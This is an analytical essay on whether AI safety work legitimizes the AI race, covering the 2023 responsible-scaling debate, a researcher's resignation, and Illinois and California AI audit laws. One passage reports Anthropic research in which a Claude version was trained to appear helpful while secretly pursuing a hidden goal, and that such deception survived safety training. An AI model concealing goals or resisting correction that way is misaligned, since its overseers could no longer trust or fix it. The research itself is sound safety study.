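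It is easier to show that talent and trust, once a developer has them, help it move faster. Money pays for computing power, and Anthropic presented its share sale to investors as a step towards reducing the dangers of AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the core of the business plan was to have AI build better AI, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to do so. Amodei wants governments to slow down that same process.

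### The 2023 dispute over responsible scaling

The best-documented argument about whether safety work makes the AI race look responsible took place in October 2023, a few weeks after Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and promised to pause if its safeguards fell short. Both sides used "RSP" for any policy of this kind.

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, defended responsible scaling policies (RSPs) in *RSPs are pauses done right*, and disclosed that he had helped draft his employer's policy. He was glad that people were campaigning for a pause, because they built public support for regulation, but he thought they had no coherent policy. A demand to "pause AI" doesn't specify who must stop doing what, or when they may start again. Under an RSP, at least in principle, a company pauses when tests find dangerous capabilities and resumes once it has adequate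 safeguards. Hubinger told his critics that he had never considered such policies sufficient and that he would also welcome a moratorium or a licensing regime.

Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy and married to Anthropic's president, wrote that he would have the whole world pause if it were up to him. Since it wasn't, he considered RSPs a robustly good compromise with people less worried than he was.

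Simeon Campos, who founded the French nonprofit SaferAI, objected to both the name and the contents of responsible scaling policies. Several experts had told him that models at the third of Anthropic's safety levels might carry a 1 percent risk of catastrophe. If so, he wrote, "catastrophic scaling" would be a more accurate term, and officials who heard "responsible" would think the risk was under control. He wanted companies to call these documents voluntary safety commitments and to state plainly what they didn't do. He also thought AI developers should have started from the risk-management methods other industries already use. Campos replied to Karnofsky's description of the policies as "robustly good" that the number of people objecting was evidence against it.

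Some advocates of a halt were angrier. They accused safety researchers of praising RSPs in public while privately believing that all progress towards more powerful AI should stop. They said these endorsements made it harder to convince politicians that the situation was an emergency. This is the legitimation charge applied to people outside the companies. It can hold even if the policies are useful, because a politician who hears a worried expert praise a company's plan will reasonably assume that the expert thinks the plan is good enough.

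The two sides agreed on more than their tone suggested. Paul Christiano, who had helped develop the idea of RSPs, wrote in *thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation. He thought even Anthropic's preliminary version reduced risk, because it made protective measures urgent and made a pause more likely if those measures weren't ready in time. A participant in the dialogue *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* called the same document "basically an RSP IOU on the most important questions". Both descriptions could be true. The two sides disagreed about how outsiders would read the promise and whether companies would keep it.

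Three years later, each side can claim that part of its forecast came true. RSPs spread as their supporters had hoped, first through the Seoul commitments and then into Californian and European rules. But Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise to stop, the feature that made its RSP a kind of pause, and no law replaced it. The critics' fear that RSPs would persuade politicians the problem was under control is harder to confirm. Most California legislators weren't persuaded, since they passed SB 1047 less than a year after this argument, when OpenAI and Anthropic had already published frameworks.

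### Why Anthropic builds what it fears

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they wanted a company that put safety first. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reported in 2023 that they also believed nobody could lead on safety through theory alone, and that the research required them to build advanced models.

A *Vox* reporter watched Hubinger present an example. He was training a version of Claude to seem helpful while secretly trying to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible. He wanted to know whether a standard training method, based on people's ratings of a model's answers, would remove the deception. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, warned that it might, simply because deceiving people is inefficient. Hubinger replied that even then he wouldn't know whether he had tried hard enough to make the model deceptive. In January 2024 his team reported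 that such hidden behaviour could survive several types of safety training, and survived best in the largest models they tried. That result supports the founders' case, because researchers with only small models might have reached a more comforting conclusion.

People who want a halt accept that some research needs capable models, but object that it doesn't need a company that sells those models and competes to make better ones. A government laboratory could do the research, or academics with access to somebody else's model. Anthropic's founders had their own doubts about the race. The company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but kept it for research because, as it explained the next year in *Core Views on AI Safety*, it didn't want to speed up progress. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Anthropic began selling Claude, on the grounds that the model was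 no longer far ahead of what the public could already use.

That decision is evidence for both sides. Holding Claude back didn't prevent the race, which suggests that a careful company can achieve little by abstaining. But the reason Anthropic gave in 2023 would only have justified staying close to the frontier. By late October 2026 Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had the best model on the market, and the leading company sets the pace that others have to match.

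Hubinger, who disclosed that he works at Anthropic, replied to critics on the Effective Altruism Forum that the company was set up "with the explicitly altruistic intent" of doing good. But the charge that safety work legitimizes the race depends on the work's net effect, which good intentions don't change.

That calculation is very sensitive to numbers that nobody knows. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe would be 10 percent without any safety-minded developer. One joins the race and speeds it up, which raises the chance to 11 percent, but its research then prevents a tenth of the catastrophes that would have followed. The risk ends up at 9.9 percent, so joining was just justified. If the research prevents only a twentieth, the risk is 10.45 percent and the company should have stayed out. Joining lowers the risk only if the research prevents more than about 9 percent of catastrophes,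 and no one can estimate the effect of a research programme that precisely.

The company's defenders can add two benefits that the example leaves out: the spread of norms such as safety frameworks, and witnesses who have seen the most advanced systems and can tell the public about them.

### Coxon's resignation

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Coxon announced on X that he had resigned after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development.

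Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* translated the whole thread, in which Coxon explained why people keep building something they think could kill them. He wrote that many at OpenAI hadn't really absorbed the danger, while people at Anthropic understood it well but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly.

Coxon's resignation supports the legitimation charge less than the headlines suggested. He told the *Journal* that Anthropic's safety efforts were sincere. He also told Axios that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to beat a competitor, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He feared that growing pressure would force it to. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that he called the safety work inadequate to that pressure, not fake. He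 gave an informed forecast but revealed no hidden test result or broken rule.

Hubinger, by then Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied within hours that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent, and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". (Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend.) He believed Anthropic was trying its best. People who defend working inside AI companies hope for this kind of candour. But in 2023 he had defended RSPs because a company that couldn't make its models safe would have to stop. Now he said his own company wasn't clearly on track to make superintelligence safe, and its policy no longer guaranteed that it would stop.

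Within a day, critics were calling the resignation a staged campaign. Some of their evidence is good. The *Journal* published its story about 18 minutes before Coxon posted, so he must have briefed the paper in advance. Amuse on X's *Follow the Power* makes this point in defence of David Sacks, who had raised the timing on a podcast. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) repeats the finding of Parker Thayer, a conservative researcher, that three professional safety advocates shared the thread within 15 minutes: Nathan Calvin of Encode, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Townhall adds that in 2022 Coxon received a $20,000 scholarship from Good Ventures, a foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, who has also invested in Anthropic.

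The most damaging report came from the technology publication Pirate Wires. Two people familiar with the matter and an email indicated that a communications firm with AI safety clients was arranging Coxon's media appearances, according to the summary in Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*. When Bret Baier of Fox News asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties, he had answered "Not at all." If Pirate Wires is right, that answer was at least misleading, and people are entitled to trust him less on other points they can't check.

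The theory that Anthropic's investors were behind the episode is much weaker. Amuse on X notes that a fund associated with Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round, has supported Encode and the AI Futures Project, but admits that no document shows Tallinn directing a post. The episode would also have been an odd way to help Anthropic. Less than seven weeks before the company published its prospectus, Coxon told more than 100 million people that it was gambling with their lives. He left before any of his shares vested, so he didn't stand to profit from its success.

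*Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) gives a more believable version. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who rejects most predictions of doom, describes Coxon as a long-standing believer with an organised network behind him, but grants that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt". Yandle's Baptists were organised too. The publicity campaign helps explain why so many people heard Coxon's warning, but it doesn't affect whether the warning was true.

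### Do warnings of extinction sell AI, or hide its present harms?

Coxon insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", because many people suspect that it was. According to the hype theory, a company that says its product could end humanity is also telling customers how powerful it is. Coxon claimed that executives and senior researchers instead tone down their fears in public to sound reasonable.

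Anthropic's prospectus allows a rough test, because a company can be sued for misleading investors. Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages, according to Boston 25 News, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. The length alone shows little, because lawyers have good reason to include everything, and the finance professor Jay Ritter says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists of risks are common in such filings. The emphasis is more revealing. Mowshowitz found that the document mentions existential risk only briefly and mostly treats misbehaving models as an ordinary engineering problem. He thinks Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission and otherwise sound like a normal company. The Los Angeles Times counted 42 uses of the phrase "Company Purpose", which refers to benefiting humanity.

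If talk of extinction sold shares, we would expect more of it in the document written to sell them. The company evidently thought investors would rather hear about its good intentions, which fits the legitimation charge better than the hype theory. Customers may differ from investors, though. Researchers could test this directly by showing two groups of businesses the same product, one with a warning about catastrophe and one without, and comparing how willing each group was to buy it.

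Another accusation is that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already causing, such as biased hiring software and disinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, University of Zurich, 2025) reports three preregistered online survey experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, and then answered questions about their concerns.

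The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they had read, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction. This is strong evidence against the distraction theory if the theory is about what ordinary people worry about.

But a survey participant can worry about one danger without worrying less about another. A legislative committee has a limited number of hearings, a foundation has a fixed budget, and a newspaper has one front page, so attention to one danger can displace attention to the other even if nobody's opinions change. The experiments didn't cover these institutions or the effects of years of such headlines. California also offers a little evidence against displacement in lawmaking, since Newsom had signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the month before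 he vetoed SB 1047. Settling the question would require tracking grants and committee agendas over time to see whether work on present harms shrank as interest in catastrophe grew, or whether both gained from the same rise in concern.

### What would the race look like without safety teams?

Testing the charge that safety work legitimizes the race would require a comparison with a world in which Anthropic never existed, or in which its safety researchers refused to work for any developer. There are too few frontier developers for a statistical study, and they all influence one another. If Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI, they might have made it more careful, or just faster. If they had gone to universities, Google and Amazon would have invested billions elsewhere, quite possibly in another AI company.

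Anthropic's delay of its next training run, announced in November 2026, comes close to an experiment. If rivals slow down too, that is evidence for leading by example. If they carry on as before, the defence loses some force, but so does the charge, because companies that ignore Anthropic when it slows down may also have paid little attention when it sped up. (They needn't behave the same way in both cases. A company may well hurry when a competitor pulls ahead and feel no urge to rest when it stumbles.)

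Other evidence would also help decide between the charge and the defence. The charge would become much more credible if surveys of pretraining researchers found that many would have stayed out of AI without an employer they considered responsible, or if a rival's internal memos showed that it had brought forward a release because of Claude. Records of a company treating its safety team mainly as a recruiting tool would also support the charge. The defence would be stronger if a discovery made at the frontier had led several developers to redesign or withhold a model, particularly if outsiders couldn't have made that discovery. It would also be stronger if a witness from inside a company gave lawmakers facts that changed a bill, rather than adding to the many opinions they already had, as Coxon did.

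### The same race as an argument against any rules

People at Anthropic say that if they stopped, somebody less careful would take the lead. Opponents of regulation make nearly the same argument about countries. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), law professor Gilad Abiri calls the belief that a nation must give up safety oversight to win the "Regulation Sacrifice". He finds it in Vice President Vance's warning to the 2025 Paris summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and in the case for a ten-year moratorium on state laws. In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030".

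Abiri argues that moving faster gains a country very little, because AI capabilities spread so quickly. The performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. If a lead lasts only months, a country that scraps its safety rules gives up permanent protections for a brief advantage. He also argues that good rules help innovation, but much of his evidence comes from environmental regulation and may not apply to AI.

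His point about short leads is also awkward for Anthropic. A careful developer that is only a few months ahead can't spend much time on safety before the others catch up, so being first is worth less than Anthropic's founders hoped. When the company best known for safety says that stopping alone is pointless, others who say so become more credible. Coxon, who had heard the argument from the inside, warned that exaggerated fear of OpenAI and China was becoming an excuse to go faster.

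People draw opposite conclusions from the race. Amodei cites it to argue for binding limits on every developer, including his own company, while supporters of the 2025 moratorium cited it to argue for fewer rules.

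## How can one tell in advance that a safety proposal will be co-opted?

The best evidence of capture, such as lobbying records, leaked memos and changes in market share, usually appears after a bill has passed or died. When advocates, funders and legislators decide whether to back a bill, they have only its text, its earlier drafts and the list of people for and against it. These are still enough to spot many of the ways a company could turn a proposal to its own purposes.

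| Question | A worrying answer | How that answer can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the cost at each size of firm? | Fixed costs or waiting times fall on small firms that compete with the leaders | Many small AI firms are the leaders' customers, and exempting a small developer may leave a dangerous model unchecked |
| Who asked for which clause? | A large developer asked for a clause that burdens its rivals more than itself | Companies also ask for sensible things, and may make their most important requests in private |
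| Who writes the standard and pays the checker? | The companies that have to meet it | Outsiders may not know enough to write a good one |
| Can an open-weight or new developer comply? | Only by keeping its weights secret or waiting for permission | Some models may be too dangerous to publish, whoever made them |
| Does the rule bind the leaders beyond their present practice? | No | A law can stop the leaders from abandoning a good practice |
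| Can lawmakers review or repeal it? | Fixed thresholds and no date for review | Companies can use a review to weaken a good rule |

The answers can't simply be added up, because a single clause, such as a licence requirement that exempts existing models, can outweigh five good answers. Most bad answers are reasons to amend a proposal rather than reject it. The questions are better at detecting barriers to entry than reputational cover, because a barrier has to appear in the rules, whereas a company can use even a good rule for publicity.

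### Three laws about auditing AI

Mandatory third-party audits are a good test case, because leading developers and many safety advocates support them while critics call them a regulatory moat. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require them of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they have.

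Two California laws that took their final form on 9 September 2026 regulate auditors without requiring any AI developer to hire one. SB 813, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets auditors with proven expertise apply to the state for the title of "independent verification organization". AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

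| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and over $500 million in yearly revenue | Auditors that apply for the title | Anyone who sells or conducts the kinds of AI audit it covers |
| Auditor independence | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other; pay can't depend on the result | Client may pay market rates, but not according to the result, and may not control the auditor | No seeking a job with the client during the audit; no relationship likely to impair independence; partial exemption for licensed accountants |
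| Legal protection for audited firms | None; other legal duties remain | An audit is relevant to a lawsuit but doesn't decide it | The summary mentions none |
| Start date | Audits from January 2028 | State must publish its criteria by January 2028 | Registration compulsory from January 2029 |

### Would mandatory audits keep competitors out?

The Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat* argues that mandatory audits would give large AI companies an advantage over small ones. It attacks a *New York Times* essay in which Dean Ball and Ben Buchanan, who had worked on AI in the Trump and Biden White Houses, asked Congress to require audits by independent experts. The Dossier argues that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can easily absorb the fixed cost of an audit but "a team of seven engineers in Miami or Austin" cannot, though it doesn't estimate that cost.

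This objection would be fair to a law that covered everyone, but SB 315 wouldn't require the seven engineers to hire an auditor until they had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and taken in more than $500 million in a year. Even a $5 million audit would then cost less than 1 percent of that year's revenue. A frontier developer with less revenue has lighter duties, such as reporting serious incidents and publishing basic facts about each new model.

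Some details of the Illinois law could still hurt smaller companies. Each large developer must pay a "pro rata share" of the cost of administering the law, but the law doesn't specify whether the shares are equal or depend on revenue. Equal shares would burden the smallest of these companies most. The definition of a frontier model is also unclear. It counts the computing power used in the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, so a start-up that adapts someone else's very large model might count as a frontier developer, though it would owe only the lighter duties. An advocate who wanted to protect start-ups could ask legislators to clarify both points.

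A shortage of auditors could do more harm than the price of an audit. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes four trade groups that called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent". If only three firms are qualified, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have hired them all, a newcomer has to wait. In Illinois it could still release its model before the audit, but it would risk a fine of up to $1 million for not having one. If a law required a clean audit before release, the same shortage would be a serious barrier to newcomers.

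California could make such a shortage worse through the fees it charges auditors. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports an estimate that running the auditor programme in an earlier version of the bill would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year. If 20 registered auditors split $5 million in fees equally, each would pay $250,000. A large accounting firm could easily afford that, but a small nonprofit evaluator might have to close. The state hasn't set the fees yet and could cover part of the cost from general taxes, so advocates still have time to ask for lower fees for small auditors.

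Open-weight developers can comply with SB 315 because its security provision covers *unreleased* weights, and the bill doesn't require them to recall or monitor copies that other people run. The private-governance proposal behind SB 813 would have been much harder on them. Ball set it out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* while he was a fellow at Fathom, which sponsored SB 813. Competing private bodies, authorised by the government, would certify developers that met a high standard of care. Developers could opt in, and those that did would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

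The original SB 813 contained a similar exchange, as the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the injured person would have had to show otherwise.

The exchange makes sense because few companies would volunteer for strict oversight if they got nothing in return. But it could also have become a moat, even though participation was voluntary. Suppose a certifier requires developers to watch for dangerous requests. A closed developer can do this and gains legal protection. An open-weight developer often can't, as Ball acknowledges, so it faces the same lawsuits without the protection, and its insurer charges more. Anyone who looked only at the cost of compulsory duties would miss this. The legislature removed the presumption before SB 813 passed.

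The Illinois law does less well on review and repeal. It has no expiry date, and its thresholds don't adjust for inflation. At 3 percent inflation, $500 million will be worth about $370 million in today's money after ten years, so the law will gradually reach somewhat smaller companies, though hardly start-ups. From 2029 a state agency must report every year and recommend any changes it thinks necessary. Developers may also satisfy the law by following a federal one, if the state finds that the federal audits are at least as strict. An expiry date would force legislators to review the law, but it would also let opponents end it just by blocking the renewal.

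### Could a company pass an audit and still be unsafe?

SB 315 is a poor moat, but companies could easily use it for reputational cover. The auditor mainly checks whether a developer has followed the framework it wrote. A company that promises to test every model for help with biological weapons but forgets one in ten could get a critical report. A company that promises only to "consider" testing could get a clean report if it considers testing but doesn't do any. A developer can also weaken its framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The audit requirement wouldn't have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause.

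The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. The law forbids each to have a financial interest in the other, but it doesn't define "financial interest". Since developers may pay their auditors, a contract as large as the one Anthropic reportedly has with Accenture might be legal. The auditor may read confidential documents, but the developer can restrict copying and note-taking. The developer can also black out trade secrets and other sensitive passages before it gives the audit report to the public and the state.

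California's laws also have weaknesses. SB 813 lets auditors propose their own tests and methods, so a company could choose the most lenient auditor, although the state may withdraw an auditor's title for bias or incompetence. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from working for a client in the year before or after an audit. The final version only forbids them to seek or accept a job with the client during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to work there soon afterwards has a reason to be lenient. Legislators may have worried that longer bans would leave nobody qualified to do the work, which is plausible in such a small field. Advocates should find out why the bill was changed and who asked for it, since the summary doesn't include either.

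It is also hard to tell who shaped the other clauses. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported SB 315, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but support for a whole bill doesn't show who wanted which part. OpenAI announced its support for California bills on AI auditors and assessors on 9 September, the day SB 813 and AB 1405 became law. The announcement isn't evidence that OpenAI influenced the bills before then, though it may have.

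The working groups that will advise California on its criteria must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. Including competitors makes it harder for one company to write the rules alone, but they could still agree on criteria that suit all of them or favour the testing methods they already use. An advocate could ask the state to publish each participant's proposals and to give seats to start-ups and open-weight developers. The law lists start-ups only among those the agency should consult as appropriate, and it doesn't mention open-weight developers.

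The audit requirement in Illinois's SB 315 only partly goes beyond what the leading companies already plan to do. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the bill as substantially modelled on the laws of California and New York, neither of which requires an audit. But the signatories of the White House accord have promised to hire auditors by the end of 2026, a year before the Illinois requirement begins. For them, the bill mainly adds fines, a published report and a ban on mutual financial interests. These additions are useful because the companies could otherwise abandon their audits or keep the results secret. Publication will probably matter more than the fines, since a $1 million fine won't deter a company that spends a thousand times as much on a training run.

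The sensible response to SB 315 is therefore to keep its limits on coverage and ask for a stronger audit. Legislators could specify what a safety framework must contain, let state experts read the whole report and stop developers from choosing their own auditors, all without adding to the burden on start-ups.

Advocates should repeat the checks whenever a bill is amended. SB 813 began as a scheme for legal protection, became a proposal for a commission that would write safety standards, and ended as a voluntary programme for auditors. It may change again. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, expects the California laws to prepare the way for compulsory audits (MLex, 2026). If she is right, criteria that hardly affect anyone today could later determine which companies may do business.

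### When the accusation is the lobbying

A company that doesn't want anyone to check its safety claims can't easily tell voters so, but it can call the proposed check a gift to big technology companies. That argument appeals both to people who distrust corporations and to people who distrust regulators. It is also easy to make, because the bill's supporters can't prove that their motives are pure. Legislators may drop a bill to avoid looking like a company's servants, even if that company's main rivals are spending millions to defeat it.

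The accusation is least trustworthy when no evidence could count against it. An accuser might treat a large developer's support for a bill as proof of capture, and its opposition as a trick or a sign that somebody else is the real beneficiary. The Dossier comes close to this. Buchanan advises Anthropic, which the *Times* essay disclosed, and the article concludes that the essay is really a memo from the company. It has no comparable evidence about Ball, so it relies on how similar his views are to Anthropic's and on his job at a think tank that has defended the company. It treats the fact that he and Buchanan served presidents of different parties as further grounds for suspicion.

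The Dossier's accusation is weak, but it also makes a good argument. It warns that the people qualified to audit AI companies mostly work for those companies or for institutions the companies fund. This is a serious problem for any audit law, regardless of Buchanan's contacts with Anthropic.

Accusers should face the same questions as the people they accuse, starting with whether they would gain if no rule passed. Andreessen Horowitz had investments to protect when it called SB 1047 a gift to big tech. The trade groups that opposed AB 1405 represent companies that might have had to pay for audits. By contrast, nothing in The Dossier's article suggests that it would profit from the defeat of an audit law. Supporters should be asked whether they would gain if a rule did pass. Consultants and evaluators would gain if audits became compulsory, and a group that campaigns for certification may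 hope to become a certifier.

It is also worth asking what change would satisfy the accuser. Someone who fears for small companies should be much happier with a bill once it exempts them. If the exemption arrives and the accuser at once finds another reason to reject the bill, the first objection probably wasn't the main one. (This isn't always true. Mozilla remained unhappy after the amendments to SB 1047, but its worry about open-source AI was the same one it had started with.)

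The trade groups' record on auditing shows how useful the question can be. They opposed AB 1405 in 2025 partly because AI auditing had no settled standards, no rules for auditors and too few resources. In 2026 the California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 813 unless legislators amended it, although the bill would have set up a commission to write standards. The Chamber reasonably objected that seven commissioners couldn't know enough about every industry that uses AI, and the legislature later dropped the commission. But if an industry opposes audits for lack of standards and then opposes the body that would write them, legislators should ask it to propose a body it would accept.

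### The cost of false alarms

Some people who fear capture might reject every rule that a large developer supports. Suppose that 20 out of 100 proposals would serve companies at the public's expense, and that large developers support 16 of those 20. They also support 32 of the 80 good proposals, because some good rules are cheap to follow, popular or useful to a careful company. Rejecting everything they support would stop 16 bad rules and 32 good ones, and would let through the four bad rules they don't support.

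Now suppose that advocates examine the 48 supported proposals clause by clause and flag three quarters of the bad ones and a quarter of the good ones. If they blocked every flagged proposal, they would stop 12 bad rules and 8 good ones. They needn't lose the 8 good ones if they ask for amendments instead. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but corporate support is a poor reason to reject a rule whenever companies often support good rules too.

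Automatically rejecting any proposal that large developers support would also let them block a bill they disliked by publicly endorsing it. In Illinois, opponents of regulatory capture would have had to reject the first audit requirement for frontier developers because OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, leaving those two companies to report on themselves.

### Safeguards, and the evidence for them

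Wei and colleagues suggest remedies for most of the 15 ways they think industry can influence policy. They have none for some of the subtler ones, such as officials' tendency to agree with people of high status or in their own social circle. They drew the remedies from the research literature and their own analysis, and haven't tested them.

Expertise inside government is the most basic safeguard. In 9 of the 17 interviews that Wei and colleagues conducted, experts described companies controlling what officials know, and an agency that can run its own tests is harder to mislead. This is a sensible argument rather than a measured effect, and expertise can also make officials more attractive to companies as hires. Good staff are expensive, but California expected to spend only $5 million to $10 million a year on its registry, about what Meta spends on federal lobbying in three to five months.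 Illinois makes large developers pay its administrative costs, so a developer can't withdraw the agency's funding after an unwelcome finding.

The evidence is much better for having someone other than the client pay the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted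 less.

The experiment tested several changes together, including a bonus for accuracy in the second year, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the central fund. Smoke is also easier to measure than the safety of an AI model. Still, the experiment is a strong reason to doubt that forbidding payment by result, as Illinois and California do, will be enough. Anthropic suggested public or pooled funding for evaluators in June 2026, but neither SB 315 nor SB 813 requires it.

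Disclosing ties is an easier but weaker safeguard, because it works only if somebody reads the disclosure and can act on it. Dan Hendrycks gave up his stake in an AI testing company after critics of SB 1047 pointed it out, which suggests that publicity can help remove a conflict of interest. But the reaction to Buchanan's disclosure shows that readers may treat a declared interest as proof of dishonesty, which could teach others to hide theirs. Illinois requires audit reports to list the people involved and any conflicts of interest, and California will require its designated auditors to report relevant changes in their funding every year.

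Adjustable thresholds can keep a law aimed at leading developers from reaching small ones as computing gets cheaper. The forecasts cover only how many models a threshold would include, so they don't show that adjusting it prevents capture. Ball also objects that several thresholds missed advanced reasoning models because these owed much of their ability to training after the original run. SB 315 partly addresses this by counting the later training. Ball would rather regulate the companies that build frontier models than individual models, and the revenue test in SB 315 partly does so. But lobbyists will target whoever can adjust a threshold, so the law should require that official or agency to publish its reasons.

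Liability doesn't depend on a regulator that companies could capture, and it applies even if a developer has passed every test. But legislators can bargain it away, as the original SB 813 would partly have done, and it does little against a company that can't pay for the harm it caused. No AI catastrophe has yet shown whether the threat of lawsuits makes developers more careful. Under the Illinois act, only the Attorney General can sue for the main penalties, though people harmed by an AI model keep any rights they have under other laws.
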